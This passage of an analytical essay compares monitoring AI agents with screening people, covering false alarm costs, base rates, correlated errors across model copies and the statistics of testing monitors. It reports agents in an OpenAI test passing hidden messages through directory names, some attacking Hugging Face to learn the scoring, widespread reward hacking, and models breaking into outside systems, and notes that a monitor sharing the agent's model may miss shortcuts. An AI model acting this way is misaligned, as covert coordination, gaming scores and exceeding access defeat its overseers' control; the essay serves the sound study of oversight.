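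The company can also run an agent again from the same starting point, with no memory of earlier runs, which airport security cannot do with a passenger. Suppose a monitor flags an agent for deleting a log file. Engineers could repeat the task 300 times, with and without a detail that might have prompted the deletion, and see how often it happens. If the agent never deleted the file again, they could be 95 percent confident that it does so in fewer than 1 percent of such runs.

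#### The cost of a false alarm

A false alarm about an agent mostly takes up review time and delays the agent's work, for example when an engineer has to approve a harmless command. A false alarm about a person can lead to months in jail. A flag too imprecise to justify stopping a person may therefore be good enough to justify checking an agent's run. If a check costs $5 and catching a bad run prevents $50,000 of damage, checking is worthwhile whenever more than about one flag in 10,000 is correct. Even the weakest monitor in the table meets that threshold when one run in 1,000 is bad.

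The number of flags can still be overwhelming. Suppose a company runs a million agent tasks a day, 1,000 of them bad, and uses the tool-use detector from the table. It would get about 193,000 flags a day, and reviewing them at five minutes each would take about 2,000 full-time reviewers. If an AI model could check each flag for ten cents, this would cost about $19,000 a day, so automated second checks make more sense here than hiring reviewers.

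Some false alarms affect people. A false alarm may lead a reviewer to read a customer's private files, and a monitor that wrongly halts an agent in a hospital could delay treatment. False alarms do more harm as agents take on work that other people depend on.

### Is misbehavior by AI agents rare?

The low rates in the table are assumptions, and some recent evidence suggests they are far too low for certain kinds of work. In August 2026, METR and Redwood Research reported on an OpenAI cybersecurity test in which about 1,200 agents were supposed to work in isolation. Some of their tasks were impossible. According to *Sacrifice Rational* (Henry, 2026), one agent found that it could leave messages for others in the directory names of a shared software store. Over the next week, the agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. METR found that about 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging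 Face, a platform for sharing AI models. They seem to have done this mainly to learn how OpenAI was scoring the test.

That is nearly 60 percent of the agents. At that rate, even the tool-use detector from the table would be right in about 85 percent of its flags, if its error rates carried over. A company in this position needs to notice the problem early and stop the test, rather than pick out one bad agent among thousands of good ones.

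AI models may often cheat on tests. Goodfire found reward hacking in 50 to 96 percent of runs across three leading open models and three widely used benchmarks. It defined reward hacking broadly, to include reasoning about hidden tests and copying a remembered solution instead of working one out. Few of these runs would cause a security emergency, though many would worry a developer.

More serious misconduct can be extremely rare. According to Goodfire, Anthropic examined 481 million transcripts when it investigated its own cybersecurity incidents. Anthropic has disclosed four incidents in which its models broke into real outside systems during tests. If all four came from those transcripts, that is about one incident per 120 million transcripts. The investigators may have missed some, and one incident can involve several transcripts, but the rate is still tens of millions of times lower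 than Goodfire's rate of reward hacking. It therefore makes little sense to quote one base rate for "AI misbehavior", or one precision for a monitor that looks for all of it.

The rate can also change quickly when agents communicate. Henry reports that during the OpenAI test, one agent assigned recruiters to persuade agents that had nearly used up their budgets to give up their runs for experiments on the scoring system.

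A monitor could use such contacts. Suppose that 40 percent of agents that have exchanged messages with a cheater also cheat, compared with 2 percent of other agents. If the error rates are the same as before, a flag from the tool-use detector would be correct about 73 percent of the time for an agent with a cheating contact and 8 percent of the time for an agent without one. Jensen and colleagues used the same idea when they averaged people's suspicion scores with those of their contacts. It could work better for agents than for people, because a company can record every message agents exchange and because most mass shooters act alone.

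### Copies of one model

Human attackers have different histories and reasons, whereas a thousand agents running the same model have the same learned tendencies and differ only in their instructions, what they have read so far and some randomness in their word choice. If one responds to an impossible task by looking for the answer key, many others given the same task probably will too. Misconduct can therefore be absent for months and then appear in hundreds of runs on the same day, even if the agents never communicate.

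This makes a large test less informative than it looks. Suppose a company tests a monitor on n harmless runs, in groups of m runs on the same task. If the outcomes within each group have a correlation of r, statisticians estimate that the test carries about as much information as

n / (1 + (m − 1) × r)

independent runs. With 3 million runs in groups of 1,000 and a correlation of 0.1, that comes to only about 30,000. If the monitor raised no false alarms, the company could be confident that its false positive rate was below about one in 10,000, instead of one in a million. Testing 3 million different tasks once each would be much better than testing 3,000 tasks 1,000 times each.

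A monitor's mistakes are correlated. If it misreads a routine command as an attack, it will flag every agent that uses the command, and if it misses a way of cheating, it will miss it in every copy of the agent. When the same model serves as both agent and monitor, its review may add little, because it may not flag a shortcut that it would take itself.

Different reviewers can fill some of these gaps. In the sabotage study, GPT-5.6 Sol fully identified two sabotage methods that no human auditor had even partly identified. Shenoy and colleagues scored each audit on how many methods it identified, with half credit for partial answers. Taking the best answer from two human audits raised the average score from 22 to 34 percent. This somewhat overstates the practical gain because it assumes someone can tell which of two conflicting answers is right.

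Similarity between copies also helps the company. A confirmed case of misconduct by one agent gives engineers a specific pattern to look for in every other copy, whereas catching one human attacker reveals little about the next. If engineers can correct the model, they correct all of its copies at once.
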